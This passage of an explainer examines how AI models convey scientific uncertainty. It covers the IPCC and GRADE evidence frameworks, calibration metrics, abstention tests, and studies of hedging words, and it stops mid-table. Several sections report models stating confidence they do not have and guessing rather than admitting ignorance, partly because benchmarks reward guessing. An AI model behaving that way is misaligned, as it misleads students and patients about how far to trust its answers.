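# How AI Explanations Express Scientific Uncertainty and Debate

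## What a scientific explanation should say about uncertainty

Students and members of the public now ask chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini to explain science, from photosynthesis homework to whether a supplement is worth buying. A good explanation gets the facts right and gives the reader some idea of how far to trust them. "Saffron relieves depression" and "carbon dioxide traps heat" sound equally certain, so a reader new to both subjects can't tell that the first claim rests on some small trials and the second on more than a century of physics.

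Scientists also have to explain uncertainty to their readers, and those in climate science and medicine have written rules for doing so. Researchers can check a model's wording against these rules.

### Three things that can be uncertain

The word "uncertain" covers three different situations. Model confidence, which is how likely the model's answer is to be right, may be low. Evidence strength, which is how well existing research supports a claim regardless of what any model knows, may be low. Or there may be scientific disagreement, where competent researchers defend different answers to the same question.

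How a reader can best respond to uncertainty depends on its source. A reader who learns that the model may be wrong can look the answer up. If the evidence for a claim is thin, looking it up helps little, because better studies don't exist yet. If researchers disagree, it helps to learn the rival answers and why people hold them.

There is a scientific consensus that humans are warming the climate, which means that the great majority of relevant experts agree, and that they agree because of the evidence. *Synthesis Report of the IPCC Sixth Assessment Report (AR6)*, by Lee, Calvin and colleagues, states that human activities "have unequivocally caused global warming". (The IPCC, or Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, is the United Nations body that assesses climate research.) Scientists can agree while the public argues loudly, so a student can't judge from a political dispute whether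 scientists are divided. For example, when the US Environmental Protection Agency moved to rescind its 2009 finding that greenhouse gases endanger health and welfare, the move prompted the National Academies to review the science again. Their report, *Effects of Human-Caused Greenhouse Gas Emissions on U.S. Climate, Health, and Welfare* (2025), concluded that the evidence of harm is "beyond scientific dispute".

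Whether saffron tea relieves depression, a question also used as a training case for models, is uncertain because there is little evidence, not because rival schools of researchers disagree. Small randomised trials, mostly of saffron extract in capsules and mostly lasting only weeks, report some benefit over placebo. There is less evidence for tea than for capsules.

In 1986 physicists discovered high-temperature superconductivity in certain copper-oxide ceramics, which carry electricity without resistance at temperatures well above those that ordinary superconductors need. They have studied these materials intensively ever since, so it would be odd to call the evidence "limited", but they still disagree about what makes the electrons pair up. Many physicists point to magnetic fluctuations, others start from the strong repulsion between electrons, and some give vibrations of the crystal a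 larger role. Researchers have used this field to test what AI models convey about an unresolved dispute.

| Question | Evidence strength | Scientific disagreement | What a well-informed model could state with confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Are humans warming the climate? | Overwhelming | None on the main point | Yes, they are |
| Does saffron tea relieve depression? | Limited | Little, since few people have studied it | Small trials of extracts look promising, and tea is mostly untested |
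| What causes high-temperature superconductivity? | A great deal of data that hasn't decided between the theories | Deep | The cause is in dispute, and these are the main proposals |

People tend to miss the last column, model confidence. A model can have high confidence that a question is open. If someone asks whether physicists agree on the cause of high-temperature superconductivity, the answer "no" deserves a probability close to 100%. A weak model may also have low confidence about a settled fact, such as the melting point of an obscure compound that chemists measured decades ago. Calibration is the match between stated confidence and how often the statements turn out true, so it concerns only model confidence and not the other two columns. A perfectly calibrated model could still give readers no information about how good the research is.

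A claim can have strong evidence and still be false. Tayebi Arasteh (2026), in *The strength of clinical evidence is recoverable from language model representations*, examines 395 medical reversals, practices that were standard until a randomised trial overturned them. Nearly all of them had an apparent evidence grade of "high" before the reversal. A textbook that called one of these practices well supported may have described the evidence of its day correctly and still been wrong about the practice's effect on patients. A cautious finding also doesn't imply a weak study. Bouzinier and Etin (2026), in *A Semantic Model of Genetic Evidence*, separate a study's soundness from how hedged its conclusion is, because a rigorous study can honestly report a null result and deserve high credibility for it.

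### How climate scientists grade their findings

*Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010) sets out a procedure that IPCC authors follow. They first consider the type, amount, quality and consistency of the evidence for a finding, and rate it as limited, medium or robust. Evidence is usually most robust when it comes from several consistent, independent lines of good work. The authors then rate the degree of agreement as low, medium or high. The two ratings form a grid of nine cells, from limited evidence with low agreement to robust evidence with high agreement.

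The author team chooses a level of confidence (very low, low, medium, high or very high) only after this step. Confidence rises toward the corner of the grid where evidence is robust and agreement is high, but no formula converts a cell into a level, and different levels can be defensible for the same cell. Where evidence is limited and agreement is low, the team assigns no level and reports only "limited evidence, low agreement". If a finding has robust evidence or high agreement but not both, the team assigns a level when it can and otherwise reports the terms for evidence and agreement.

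The grid seems better than a single scale for the purposes of explanation. On a single scale from shaky to solid, saffron and superconductivity would both land somewhere near the bottom. On the grid they come apart. Saffron belongs on the limited-evidence side, whereas the superconductivity debate looks more like robust evidence with low agreement. (The IPCC grades neither, of course, so this placement is only rough.)

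Likelihood is a separate scale that is easy to confuse with confidence. It gives the probability of an outcome, and authors use it when they have numbers from observations, models or a formal survey of experts. Mastrandrea and colleagues define the main terms as follows.

| Term | Probability of the outcome |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99% or more |
| Very likely | 90% or more |
| Likely | 66% or more |
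| About as likely as not | between 33% and 66% |
| Unlikely | 33% or less |
| Very unlikely | 10% or less |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 1% or less |

A coin toss shows how likelihood differs from confidence. Heads is "about as likely as not", and anyone who has examined the coin can say so with very high confidence. Mastrandrea and colleagues warn authors not to read confidence as a probability, and not to write "about as likely as not" when they mean that they don't know. Authors who give a probability should normally already have high confidence in the analysis, so they often leave the confidence level unstated.

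Authors should make a statement only as precise as their knowledge allows. If they understand the processes behind a quantity poorly, they assign no confidence and explain what the quantity depends on. If they know its direction but not its size, they state their confidence in the direction. As their knowledge improves, they give an order of magnitude, then a range, then a probability, and finally a full probability distribution. In every case, they should include a "traceable account", a description in the text of how they weighed the evidence and the agreement. Where the evidence is overwhelming, they may state a fact without qualifiers.

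Claims with different levels of certainty can appear within a page or two of each other. Lee and colleagues state that humans have "unequivocally" caused global warming. Nearby, they give a likely range of 0.8–1.3°C for the warming humans had caused by 2010–2019, and report with medium confidence that climate change has slowed the growth of farm productivity worldwide over the past 50 years. It therefore makes more sense to describe particular claims as settled than climate science as a whole, and an explanation that hedges every claim is wrong in much the same way as one that hedges none.

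The system has known weaknesses. Janzwood (2020), in *Confident, likely, or both*, notes that the IPCC hadn't updated the framework since 2010, despite complaints that authors applied it inconsistently and that the distinctions between its scales were unclear. The published statements are also a selective sample, because the guidance reserves low and very low confidence for areas of major concern, and authors seem to follow it. Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth (2023), in *CLIMATEX*, collected 8,094 labelled statements from the latest IPCC reports and left out the "very low confidence" category because it was almost entirely absent. A test for models built from IPCC sentences will therefore include hardly any of the least certain claims.

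### How medicine grades a body of evidence

The medical counterpart is GRADE (Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation). More than 100 organisations, including the World Health Organization, have adopted it, according to *Completing ‘Summary of findings’ tables and grading the certainty of the evidence* (Schünemann, Higgins and colleagues, 2024). This is a chapter in the handbook of Cochrane, a network that publishes systematic reviews, which gather and appraise all the studies on a question.

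Reviewers who use GRADE look at all the studies that bear on one outcome of a treatment and rate how close the estimated effect is likely to be to the true one. *Assessing certainty of evidence*, from Australia's National Health and Medical Research Council (NHMRC), defines the four levels. High certainty means reviewers are very confident the true effect lies close to the estimate. At moderate certainty, the true effect is probably close to the estimate but could be substantially different. At low certainty, it may well be substantially different, and at very low certainty, it probably is.

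The rating starts from the kind of study. Randomised trials, in which chance decides who gets the treatment, start at high. Observational studies start at low, because the people who took a treatment may differ from those who didn't in ways that statistical adjustment fails to remove, as Guyatt, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Core GRADE 4*, explain. Reviewers then look for five reasons to move the rating down:

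- risk of bias, such as trials in which patients or assessors knew who had received the treatment;
- inconsistency, where studies give widely differing results and nobody can explain why;
- indirectness, where the studies used different people, treatments or outcomes from the ones in question;
- imprecision, where there are so few participants or events that the estimate could be far off;
- publication bias, where studies with disappointing results have probably stayed in a drawer.

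A serious problem usually lowers the rating by one level and a very serious one lowers it by two, and the lowest possible rating is "very low". Ratings can also rise, mostly for observational studies, for example when the effect is very large or increases with the dose.

A worked table in the Cochrane chapter, on compression stockings for long flights, shows why evidence is rated separately for each outcome of a treatment. For blood clots without symptoms, nine trials with 2,637 passengers suggest that stockings cut the risk by about 90%, from 10 in 1,000 to 1 in 1,000 for people at low risk. Schünemann and colleagues rate that evidence high. For clots in surface veins, the estimate is a fall from 13 to 6 in 1,000, but the margin of error includes a small increase, so the rating is moderate. The evidence on leg swelling is rated low even though the estimated effect is large and precise, a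 drop of 4.7 points on a ten-point scale with a margin of 0.2 either way, because nobody had validated the scale and the people using it knew who was wearing stockings. An explanation that gives a single evidence grade for whether flight stockings work will therefore misstate the evidence for at least one of these outcomes.

The same chapter matches certainty grades to ordinary words. A second table, on probiotics for children taking antibiotics, uses "probably decreases" for the moderate-certainty finding on diarrhoea in children under five and "may decrease" for the low-certainty finding in older children. A hedge is any word or phrase that weakens a claim, and in a Cochrane review it is supposed to show how certain the evidence is. Most people who read "may" in a chatbot's answer have no such guide to what it means.

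Saffron tea can illustrate how to use the list, though a real rating would need a systematic review. The trials are randomised, so the rating starts at high. They are small, which suggests imprecision, and most tested extract in capsules, which makes them indirect evidence about tea. Lowering the rating one level for each problem brings it to "low", and a strict reviewer might find reasons to lower it further. A helpful answer would give the reader those reasons along with the hedge, since "early studies suggest" leaves out that hardly anyone has studied the tea.

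GRADE is less useful for superconductivity. Reviewers mostly use it for questions about the size of an effect, and it has no separate criterion for agreement among experts. The closest criterion is inconsistency, which covers conflicting results, but physicists can accept the same results and still disagree about what explains them.

### Reliable, revisable, and false balance

Science teachers, too, want students to learn that scientific knowledge is reliable enough to act on and also open to revision. The Next Generation Science Standards, which many US states use, include the idea that scientific knowledge can change in light of new evidence. Students who hear only about revision may conclude that the germ theory of disease is as provisional as diet advice, while the first correction may look like a scandal to students who have been taught only that science is reliable.

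Revision can also make scientific claims more certain. Medical reversals overturned well-supported claims, but much of the revision in climate science has been toward greater certainty. The National Academies committee found that much of what was uncertain or tentative in 2009 is now resolved. An explanation that still hedges those points is out of date.

False balance means presenting a settled question as though its two sides had comparable support. The idea became prominent through studies of climate reporting. *Balance as Bias* (Maxwell Boykoff and Jules Boykoff, 2004) examined a sample of articles on global warming from four major US newspapers, published between 1988 and 2002. About 53% of them gave roughly equal attention to the view that humans contribute to warming and the view that natural variation alone explains it. The reporters may not have meant to mislead anyone. Quoting both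 sides is sensible when the subject is a tax bill, but it misleads readers when nearly all the experts and the evidence are on one side.

A model can make the same mistake of treating a settled question as open, or the opposite mistake of presenting one theory of superconductivity as the answer. A general instruction to "present both sides" corrects the second mistake but causes the first. Mastrandrea and colleagues ask IPCC authors to decide early where to describe a range of views and where a collective finding is appropriate. An explainer has to make that judgement for each claim, which requires knowing the state of the field.

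### Where a model's tone comes from

A language model writes an answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, given the text so far, and selects one. It learns these probabilities by training to predict the next token across an enormous collection of text, followed by further training that rewards some answers over others, often according to what human raters prefer. This process shapes tone as well as content. Whether "may" appears in a sentence about saffron depends partly on how people have written about saffron, including shopkeepers as well as reviewers, and the later training can favour a confident style if raters like it. No step requires the model to check the strength of the evidence and set the wording to match. The tone may still be right, since a model trained on thousands of careful reviews may have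 learned which claims they hedge, and one that searches the web may find a graded review and follow it. But testing is needed to establish whether tone matches evidence, and the results so far are not encouraging. Tayebi Arasteh, summing up earlier work, writes that models' stated certainty frequently fails to track even whether their answers are correct.

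## Calibration tests: does stated confidence match being right?

Researchers can fairly easily check whether a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right, provided they use questions with known answers. For each question, they ask the model for an answer and the probability that the answer is right. They mark the answers, group them by stated probability (50–59%, 60–69% and so on), and calculate the share of each group that was correct. A well-calibrated model gets about 65% of the 60–69% group right, while a model that gets only 40% of that group right is overconfident. Because the model states its confidence as a number, researchers don't have to decide what probability a hedge such as "probably" stands for.

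### Scoring the answers

Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between the stated probability and the share correct, with larger groups counting for more:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\left|\bar{p}_b - \bar{y}_b\right|$$

Here $n_b$ is the number of answers in group $b$, $N$ is the total number of answers, $\bar{p}_b$ is the group's average stated probability, and $\bar{y}_b$ is the share of its answers that were correct.

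The Brier score needs no groups. It is the average squared gap between each stated probability $p_i$ and the outcome $y_i$, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i (p_i - y_i)^2$$

Suppose a model answers ten chemistry questions, gives 90% confidence each time, and gets seven right. All ten answers fall in one group, so the ECE is 0.90 − 0.70 = 0.20. For the Brier score, each right answer adds (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 and each wrong one adds 0.9² = 0.81. The total is 2.50 and the average is 0.25. This is no better than giving 50% every time, which also scores 0.25 because every answer, right or wrong, adds 0.25. If the model had given 70% each time, it would have scored better, at 0.21.

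No other single figure would have beaten 70%. If a model is right with probability $q$ and gives the figure $p$, its expected Brier score is $(p-q)^2 + q(1-q)$. The second term doesn't depend on $p$, so the score is lowest when $p = q$. A scoring rule is proper if reporting the true probability gives the best expected score, and strictly proper, as the Brier score is, if no other report does as well. Some reasonable-looking scores aren't proper. One is the plain gap between $p$ and the outcome, without squaring. In the chemistry example, it averages 0.42 if the model gives 70%, 0.34 if it gives 90%, and 0.30 if it gives 100%, so training a model on this score would teach it to exaggerate.

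ECE isn't a strictly proper scoring rule either, and a model can score well on it without being useful. Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026), in *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models*, point out that a model is perfectly calibrated if it always gives its overall accuracy as its confidence. In the chemistry example, giving 70% for every answer brings the ECE to zero, but the student still can't tell which three answers are wrong.

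To help the student, the model needs discrimination, which is the ability to give higher confidence to true statements than to false ones. The usual measure is AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. For example, if a model gives three right answers with 90%, 80% and 60% confidence and two wrong answers with 70% and 50%, the right answer has the higher confidence in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. If the model lowered every confidence figure by 40 points, the AUROC wouldn't change, because it depends only on the order.

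A model can do much better on calibration than on discrimination, or the reverse. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, asked OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra to list 100 open mathematical conjectures in geometric analysis that it had at least a 50% chance of settling, and to give a probability for each. The model then spent about three weeks on them. After the team removed problems that turned out to be already solved or badly stated, 87 remained.

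| Stated chance of success | Conjectures | Average stated chance | Share solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50–59% | 42 | 52.5% | 4.8% |
| 60–69% | 19 | 62.1% | 5.3% |
| 70–79% | 17 | 72.4% | 17.6% |
| 80–89% | 8 | 82.5% | 37.5% |
| 90–99% | 1 | 90.0% | 0% |

If the model's probabilities had been accurate, it would have solved about 54 of the open conjectures. It solved nine, and a computer checked the proofs. The ECE was 0.513. The Brier score was 0.351, worse than the 0.25 it would have got by saying 50% every time or the roughly 0.09 by saying 10%. The AUROC was 0.714, so the model's ranking of the problems was still informative. It solved 4 of the 17 problems it had given 75% or more, and 5 of the other 70. A mathematician could use these probabilities to choose which problem to try first, but not to predict whether the attempt would succeed.

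The model chose the problems itself and kept only those with forecasts of 50% or higher, so the results don't cover its lower forecasts. It also made the forecasts before any attempt at the problems, whereas a student usually wants to know whether an answer already on the screen is right.

### Three ways to get a confidence figure

The simplest way to get a model's confidence is to ask it to write a number, such as "90%", after its answer. Anyone with a chatbot can do this.

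Researchers can also measure confidence from the token probabilities that the model computes as it writes. If the model answers "B" to a multiple-choice question, the probability it assigned to "B" is taken as its confidence in that answer. In a variant, researchers ask the model whether its own answer is true and use the probability of "True". Both methods require access to the model's internals or a company willing to release the probabilities, and not every company is.

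Researchers can also ask the model the same question many times and count how often its answers agree. If eight out of ten answers reach the same conclusion, the confidence is 80%. Answers agree if they mean the same thing, so "the mitochondria" and "mitochondria make it" count as the same answer.

On medical questions, models' stated confidence has been a poor guide to whether their answers are right. Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues (2025), in *Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions*, gave nine models 2,522 questions from the US medical licensing exam. The models nearly always stated a confidence above 80, in multiples of five, whether they were right or wrong. GPT-3.5 typically stated 100 and was right about 60% of the time. In every model, token probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones much better than stated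 confidence did. But the models were from 2024, and the stronger ones did better on both measures.

A low Brier score on an easy test mostly reflects how easy the test was. GPT-4o, the strongest of the nine models, scored 0.10 for its stated confidence, but it also got 89% of the questions right. A model with that accuracy could score 0.10 by stating 89% confidence in every answer.

In the largest comparison on science questions, only agreement among ten sampled answers was well calibrated across models and datasets. Müller, Popovič and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails*, collected 685,000 responses from up to 20 open-weight (publicly downloadable) models on seven datasets, ranging from school science to GPQA, a set of expert-level questions written to be hard to answer with a web search. Stated confidence bunched at a few high values, and in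 models with ordinary chatbot training it showed no correlation with accuracy. OpenAI's gpt-oss models, which reason at length before answering, did somewhat better on the hardest questions. The training that turns a text predictor into a chatbot seems to push nearly all the token probability onto one option whatever the question, although this varied by developer and the study couldn't establish the cause.

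That result doesn't hold for every kind of question. Matta and colleagues tested a Qwen reasoning model from the Chinese company Alibaba on 1,500 questions from SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, and sampled 16 answers to each. Agreement among the answers was again clearly best on discrimination. Its calibration was also far better than the alternatives, but still poor, with a root-mean-square calibration error of 0.251, against 0.778 for stated confidence and 0.700 for token probabilities.

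Tests on newer models haven't settled whether stated numbers or token probabilities are the better measure of confidence. In *Each Insufficient in Its Own Way*, Li, Shung and Stadie (2026) gave models partial information about a patient and, before any diagnosis, measured how confident the models were that it was enough to diagnose the patient correctly. They used real emergency admissions from the MIMIC dataset and licensing-exam questions from MedQA. The table gives AUROC figures from three of these studies.

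| Study | Model | Questions | Stated number | Token probability | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bentegeac and colleagues | Nine models from 2024 | 2,522 exam questions | 0.51–0.70 | 0.71–0.87 | – |
| Matta and colleagues | Qwen-30B-A3B-Thinking | 1,500 factual questions | 0.559 | 0.596 | 0.825 |
| Li and colleagues | Kimi K2.6 | MIMIC | 0.686 | 0.686 | – |
| Li and colleagues | Kimi K2.6 | MedQA | 0.650 | 0.707 | – |
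| Li and colleagues | Qwen3.8-27B | MIMIC | 0.770 | 0.788 | – |
| Li and colleagues | Qwen3.8-27B | MedQA | 0.772 | 0.744 | – |

The rows are only roughly comparable because the studies define token probability differently. Bentegeac and colleagues use the probability of the answer's letter, Matta and colleagues use that of "True", and Li and colleagues use that of choosing to answer rather than ask for more information. Still, in the clinical tests, stated numbers from the 2026 models look more informative than those from the 2024 models, which in several cases were barely better than chance.

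Poor calibration is also easier to repair than poor discrimination. On the MIMIC cases, Kimi's token probabilities had a Brier score of 0.219, much worse than the 0.131 for its stated confidence. Li and colleagues rescaled the token probabilities using a standard correction fitted to results on practice cases. The Brier score fell to 0.124, but the AUROC stayed at exactly 0.686 because this rescaling can't change the order of the probabilities. Rescaling also can't separate right answers from wrong ones if a model gives both 95%.

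For a teaching tool, agreement looks like the best of these signals, but the tool has to generate ten or more answers to show one. A model can also make the same mistake every time, as Müller and colleagues acknowledge. A model that has learned a common misconception about why the seasons change, presumably the kind of error a teacher would most want to catch, may repeat it in all ten answers and score 100% for confidence.

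### Declining to answer

If a model's confidence is informative, a tool can use it to decide when to abstain, which means declining to answer or saying that the answer isn't known. The usual method is to answer only when confidence is above a set threshold. Researchers then report both coverage (the share of questions the system answers) and the error rate on those answers.

In Bentegeac and colleagues' GPT-4o results, answers above the best cut-off for token probability were 98% correct, and those below it were 66% correct. By a rough calculation from their figures, a system that withheld answers below the cut-off would answer about 72% of the questions, and its accuracy would rise from 89% to 98%. But about two-thirds of the withheld answers would have been correct. That trade-off may be acceptable for a doctor, but less clearly so for a student revising for an exam.

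*Knowing When Not to Answer* (Abdaljalil, Serpedin and Kurban, 2026) describes a system that uses evidence, rather than the model's estimate of its own knowledge, to decide when to abstain. A language model breaks a scientific claim into the conditions that must hold for it to be true. A separate, smaller model compares each condition with sentences from the research and scores how strongly they support or contradict it. Fixed rules turn these scores into a verdict, and a single contradicted condition is enough to reject the claim. Confidence is the largest gap between support and contradiction on any essential condition, and the system abstains when that gap is too small.

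Abdaljalil and colleagues ran the system with six language models on two datasets. SciFact consists of scientific claims to label as supported, refuted or lacking enough information, and PubMedQA consists of biomedical questions with the answers yes, no or maybe. On SciFact, error fell from about 60% when the system answered everything to about 51% when it answered 80% of the claims. On PubMedQA, error was slightly higher at 80% coverage than at full coverage for all six models, rising from 51.5% to 56% for GPT-4o mini, for example. They conclude that abstention cuts error substantially on both datasets, often by half, but any halving must come at much lower coverage, where the system leaves a large share of the questions unanswered.

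The SciFact result has a further problem. When Abdaljalil and colleagues switched off the evidence check, the system defaulted to a noncommittal verdict every time and scored 100%. That is possible only if "not enough information" was the correct label for every claim they tested. The SciFact figures therefore measure how often the system wrongly labels a claim as supported or refuted when the evidence is missing, but they don't show whether it can tell good evidence from bad.

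Artificial Analysis, a company that independently tests AI models, runs a larger and more current test of abstention. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes the original version, which had 6,000 difficult factual questions in fields including health, law and science. Models work from memory, without web search, and are told to answer only if confident, because not answering is better than answering wrongly. Another model marks each response as correct, partially correct, incorrect or not attempted.

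The company's "hallucination rate", which amounts to a rate of guessing when the answer isn't known, is

$$\text{rate} = \frac{\text{incorrect}}{\text{incorrect} + \text{partially correct} + \text{not attempted}}$$

The denominator leaves out every question the model got right, so the rate is not the share of all answers that were wrong. In figures released with Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), when GPT-6.2 Astra failed to give a fully correct answer, it gave a wrong one 59% of the time and otherwise gave a partial answer or declined. In late October 2026, Artificial Analysis' figures for other leading models were 50% for Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

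A model that knows a lot can have a high guessing rate while giving few wrong answers, because the rate counts only the questions it didn't get right. According to Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the current version of the test, Claude Fable 5.2 answers 79% of the questions correctly and has a net score of 67, which is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong. It therefore answers about 12% of the questions wrong, out of the 21% it didn't get right, so its guessing rate is roughly 57%. A student who asked it these questions would see a false answer about one time in eight. LFM3-1.7B, a tiny model, has one of the lowest guessing rates on the page, 8%. A model can get a low rate by knowing little and mostly declining to answer.

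Some of the wrong answers counted as "guessing" may also be ones the model was confident in, and the test collects no probabilities that could separate these from guesses. The rate also varies with reasoning effort. Gemini 4 Carbon's was 11% at high effort and 4% at medium. Still, the gap between 59% and 4% is large enough to show that leading models under the same instruction differ greatly in how readily they answer "I don't know."

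### Does grading reward guessing?

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), a paper by OpenAI researchers, argues that models guess so much because the tests used to rank them encourage it. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so guessing scores better on average than abstaining if the model has any chance of being right. A blind guess on a question with four options is worth an average of a quarter of a point. A developer who chooses between versions of a model by their test scores will therefore tend to choose the one that guesses. In the paper's review of evaluations on popular leaderboards, only WildBench gave even minimal credit for expressing uncertainty.

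OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, written for general readers, compares two of the company's models on SimpleQA. gpt-5-thinking-mini declined to answer 52% of the questions, while the older o4-mini declined 1%. A scoreboard that counts only right answers gives no credit for declining.

The obvious remedy is a penalty for wrong answers. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses $k$ points and abstaining earns nothing. A model with probability $p$ of being right then gains on average by answering only when $p - k(1-p) > 0$, or $p > k/(1+k)$. With $k = 1$ the threshold is 50%, and with $k = 9$ it is 90%. Jackson and colleagues adopted this idea for AA-Omniscience, citing the OpenAI argument, and set the penalty at 1. They acknowledge that a model that declined every question would have scored 0 and come fourth out of 36. A penalty of 1 is also mild, since a model can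 improve its expected score by answering whenever it is 51% sure.

Nobody seems to dispute the arithmetic, but it is much less clear how much of the guessing it explains. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) accepts the argument and adds other causes. Training on human ratings can reward confident answers whether or not they are correct, and fine-tuning can sharpen a model's probabilities, making it appear more certain. If these causes matter a lot, better scoreboards will help only partly, because the people rating the answers will still prefer confident ones.

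There is some evidence that developers can reduce guessing without making their models less useful. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) found that the guessing rate had fallen from 92% in GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% in GPT-6 Astra, with no loss of accuracy. That test used an older set of questions, so the 51% isn't comparable with the later 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra. The drop fits the OpenAI argument because it suggests that training can change how often models guess, but it doesn't show that grading caused the guessing. Asking for a probability with every answer and scoring it with a strictly proper rule would more directly remove the incentive to guess, since a model that is 30% sure then gets its best expected score by giving 30%.

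### Questions with no answer key

All of these tests require answers that can be marked right or wrong. Müller and colleagues kept to multiple-choice and numerical questions for this reason. If human raters or another model had judged open-ended answers, the researchers could not have separated errors in the judging from errors in the confidence. Even the test on unsolved mathematics had a way to mark answers, because a computer can check a proof once someone finds it.

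There is no such answer key for what makes electrons pair up in a high-temperature superconductor. If a model answers "magnetic fluctuations" at 80%, nobody can enter a 1 or a 0 in the Brier formula. Agreement among repeated answers could even mislead. A model that names magnetic fluctuations ten times out of ten would register as fully confident, although the field is split, and one that varied its answer would register as uncertain, although it may have learned about the dispute. Researchers could put "Do physicists agree on the cause?" in a calibration test, since that question has an answer, but they couldn't use the test to grade the explanation that follows, which has to describe the rival theories and how much support each has.

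## Tests of wording: do hedges carry the model's confidence?

Few students ask a chatbot to state its confidence as a percentage. If an answer is unreliable, their only warning may be a word such as "may" or "probably". Researchers test the wording separately because a model could have well-calibrated confidence and still word every answer the same way.

Tests of wording first find the hedges in an answer and the strengtheners, such as "certainly". They then turn each of these markers into a number between 0 and 1 and compare it with the model's confidence or with whether the answer was right. Most of the difficulty is in choosing the number, because there are several ways to do it and they can give very different results.

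### One sentence, several numbers

Alibaba's Qwen3-32B answered a question from SciQ, a set of science exam questions, with "It is likely that the gas used in carbonated beverages is carbon dioxide." The answer is correct and undisputed. The example comes from *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (Liu and Cohan, 2026), which measured the model's confidence by sampling 20 more answers to the question and having another model check whether any contradicted the sentence. None did, so the confidence was 1.00.

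Asking people is the most direct way to put a number on "likely". Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, pooled surveys from psychology and decision research into a table of 115 phrases, with an average of 336 ratings per phrase. The table gives "likely" a probability of 0.655 and "very likely" 0.853. The IPCC reserves "very likely" for probabilities of 90% or more, so people who don't know its definitions will probably read the phrase as slightly weaker than the IPCC intended.

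Automatic scorers can rate whole sentences inexpensively. Liu and Cohan asked a Gemini model to rate how decisive sentences sound, and those containing "likely" averaged 0.71. In *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?*, Tao, Yeh and colleagues (2025) trained a small model for this task. They trained one version on sentences that other models had written at set levels of confidence. The target score for the "moderate" level, which included sentences with "likely", was 0.75.

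The remaining method values a hedge by how often the model's answers containing it are right, rather than by how people interpret it. If a model uses "likely" in 50 answers and 45 of them are right, "likely" has a value of 0.90 for that model. Duan and colleagues used a more elaborate version, fitting values for all the phrases together to predict whether GPT-4o's answers were right. On SciQ, the fitted value for "likely" was 0.000.

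| How "likely" gets its number | Value |
|---|---|
| Human ratings (Duan and colleagues) | 0.655 |
| Automatic scorer (Liu and Cohan) | 0.71 |
| Fitted to GPT-4o's right and wrong answers on SciQ (Duan and colleagues) | 0.000 |
| Qwen3-32B's average confidence when it uses "likely" on SciQ (Liu and Cohan) | 0.96 |

Qwen's sentence is underconfident by the first two values and almost exactly right by the last, which measures how Qwen itself uses the word. The third value comes from a different model, but a reader who applied it here would conclude that the answer was almost certainly wrong.

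The 0.000 for "likely" doesn't mean that every GPT-4o answer containing the word was wrong, because Duan and colleagues average the values of all the markers in an answer. An answer with both "likely" and "I think" (0.710) gets 0.355. Some of the values also seem to be based on little data. "Very likely", "can" and "reasonable to assume" all have exactly 0.355, and "confident", "positive" and "sure" all have 0.839. The prompt gave the model a list of uncertainty phrases and told it to use some in its answer, which may have produced hedges where the model had no doubt. The value for any one phrase is therefore unreliable. The overall order is more informative, since "I think" ranks above "almost certain" (0.677), which people put at 0.920.

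The values people assign to hedges still separated a model's right answers from its wrong ones better than chance in seven of eight combinations of model and dataset. The exception was GPT-4o on school maths problems, where the AUROC was 0.41 with human values and about 0.6 with fitted values. Values fitted to one model also worked moderately well on others, with AUROCs of 0.60 to 0.72 on SciQ, so models seem to depart from human usage in partly similar ways.

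### Scoring faithful wording

Wording is faithful when its expressed certainty matches the model's own confidence. The usual score subtracts the average gap between the two from 1:

$$F = 1 - \frac{1}{L}\sum_{l=1}^{L}\left|d_l - c_l\right|$$

Here $L$ is the number of sentences in the answer, $d_l$ is how decisive sentence $l$ sounds to people, and $c_l$ is the model's confidence in it. The carbon dioxide sentence has a decisiveness of 0.71 and a confidence of 1.00, so it scores 0.71.

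A model that is nearly always confident could get a high average by never hedging. To prevent this, researchers sort the answers into ten equal bands of confidence and give each band the same weight. If a model always sounds fully certain, $d$ is 1 and the score for each answer is $c$, which averages 0.5 across the range from 0 to 1. A model whose wording is unrelated to its confidence therefore scores 0.5.

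A model that gives the same wrong answer in all 20 samples, without a hedge, also gets a perfect score for faithful wording.

### Do models have a scale of their own?

Models may use hedges consistently but with different meanings than readers expect. If "perhaps" always went with 80% confidence, a teaching tool could translate it for the student. Liu and Cohan tested this idea on 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and 11 datasets. They told each model to answer briefly, using at most one phrase per sentence to mark its confidence, and then averaged the model's confidence over all sentences containing a given phrase. The table gives some of these averages for Qwen3-32B. PopQA consists of questions about people, films and books, many of them obscure. In HaluEval, the model judges whether a given response contains made-up information.

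| Phrase | PopQA | HaluEval | SciQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probably | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.96 |
| Likely | 0.63 | 0.66 | 0.96 |
| Might | 0.55 | 0.46 | 0.86 |
| Possibly | 0.50 | 0.24 | 0.86 |

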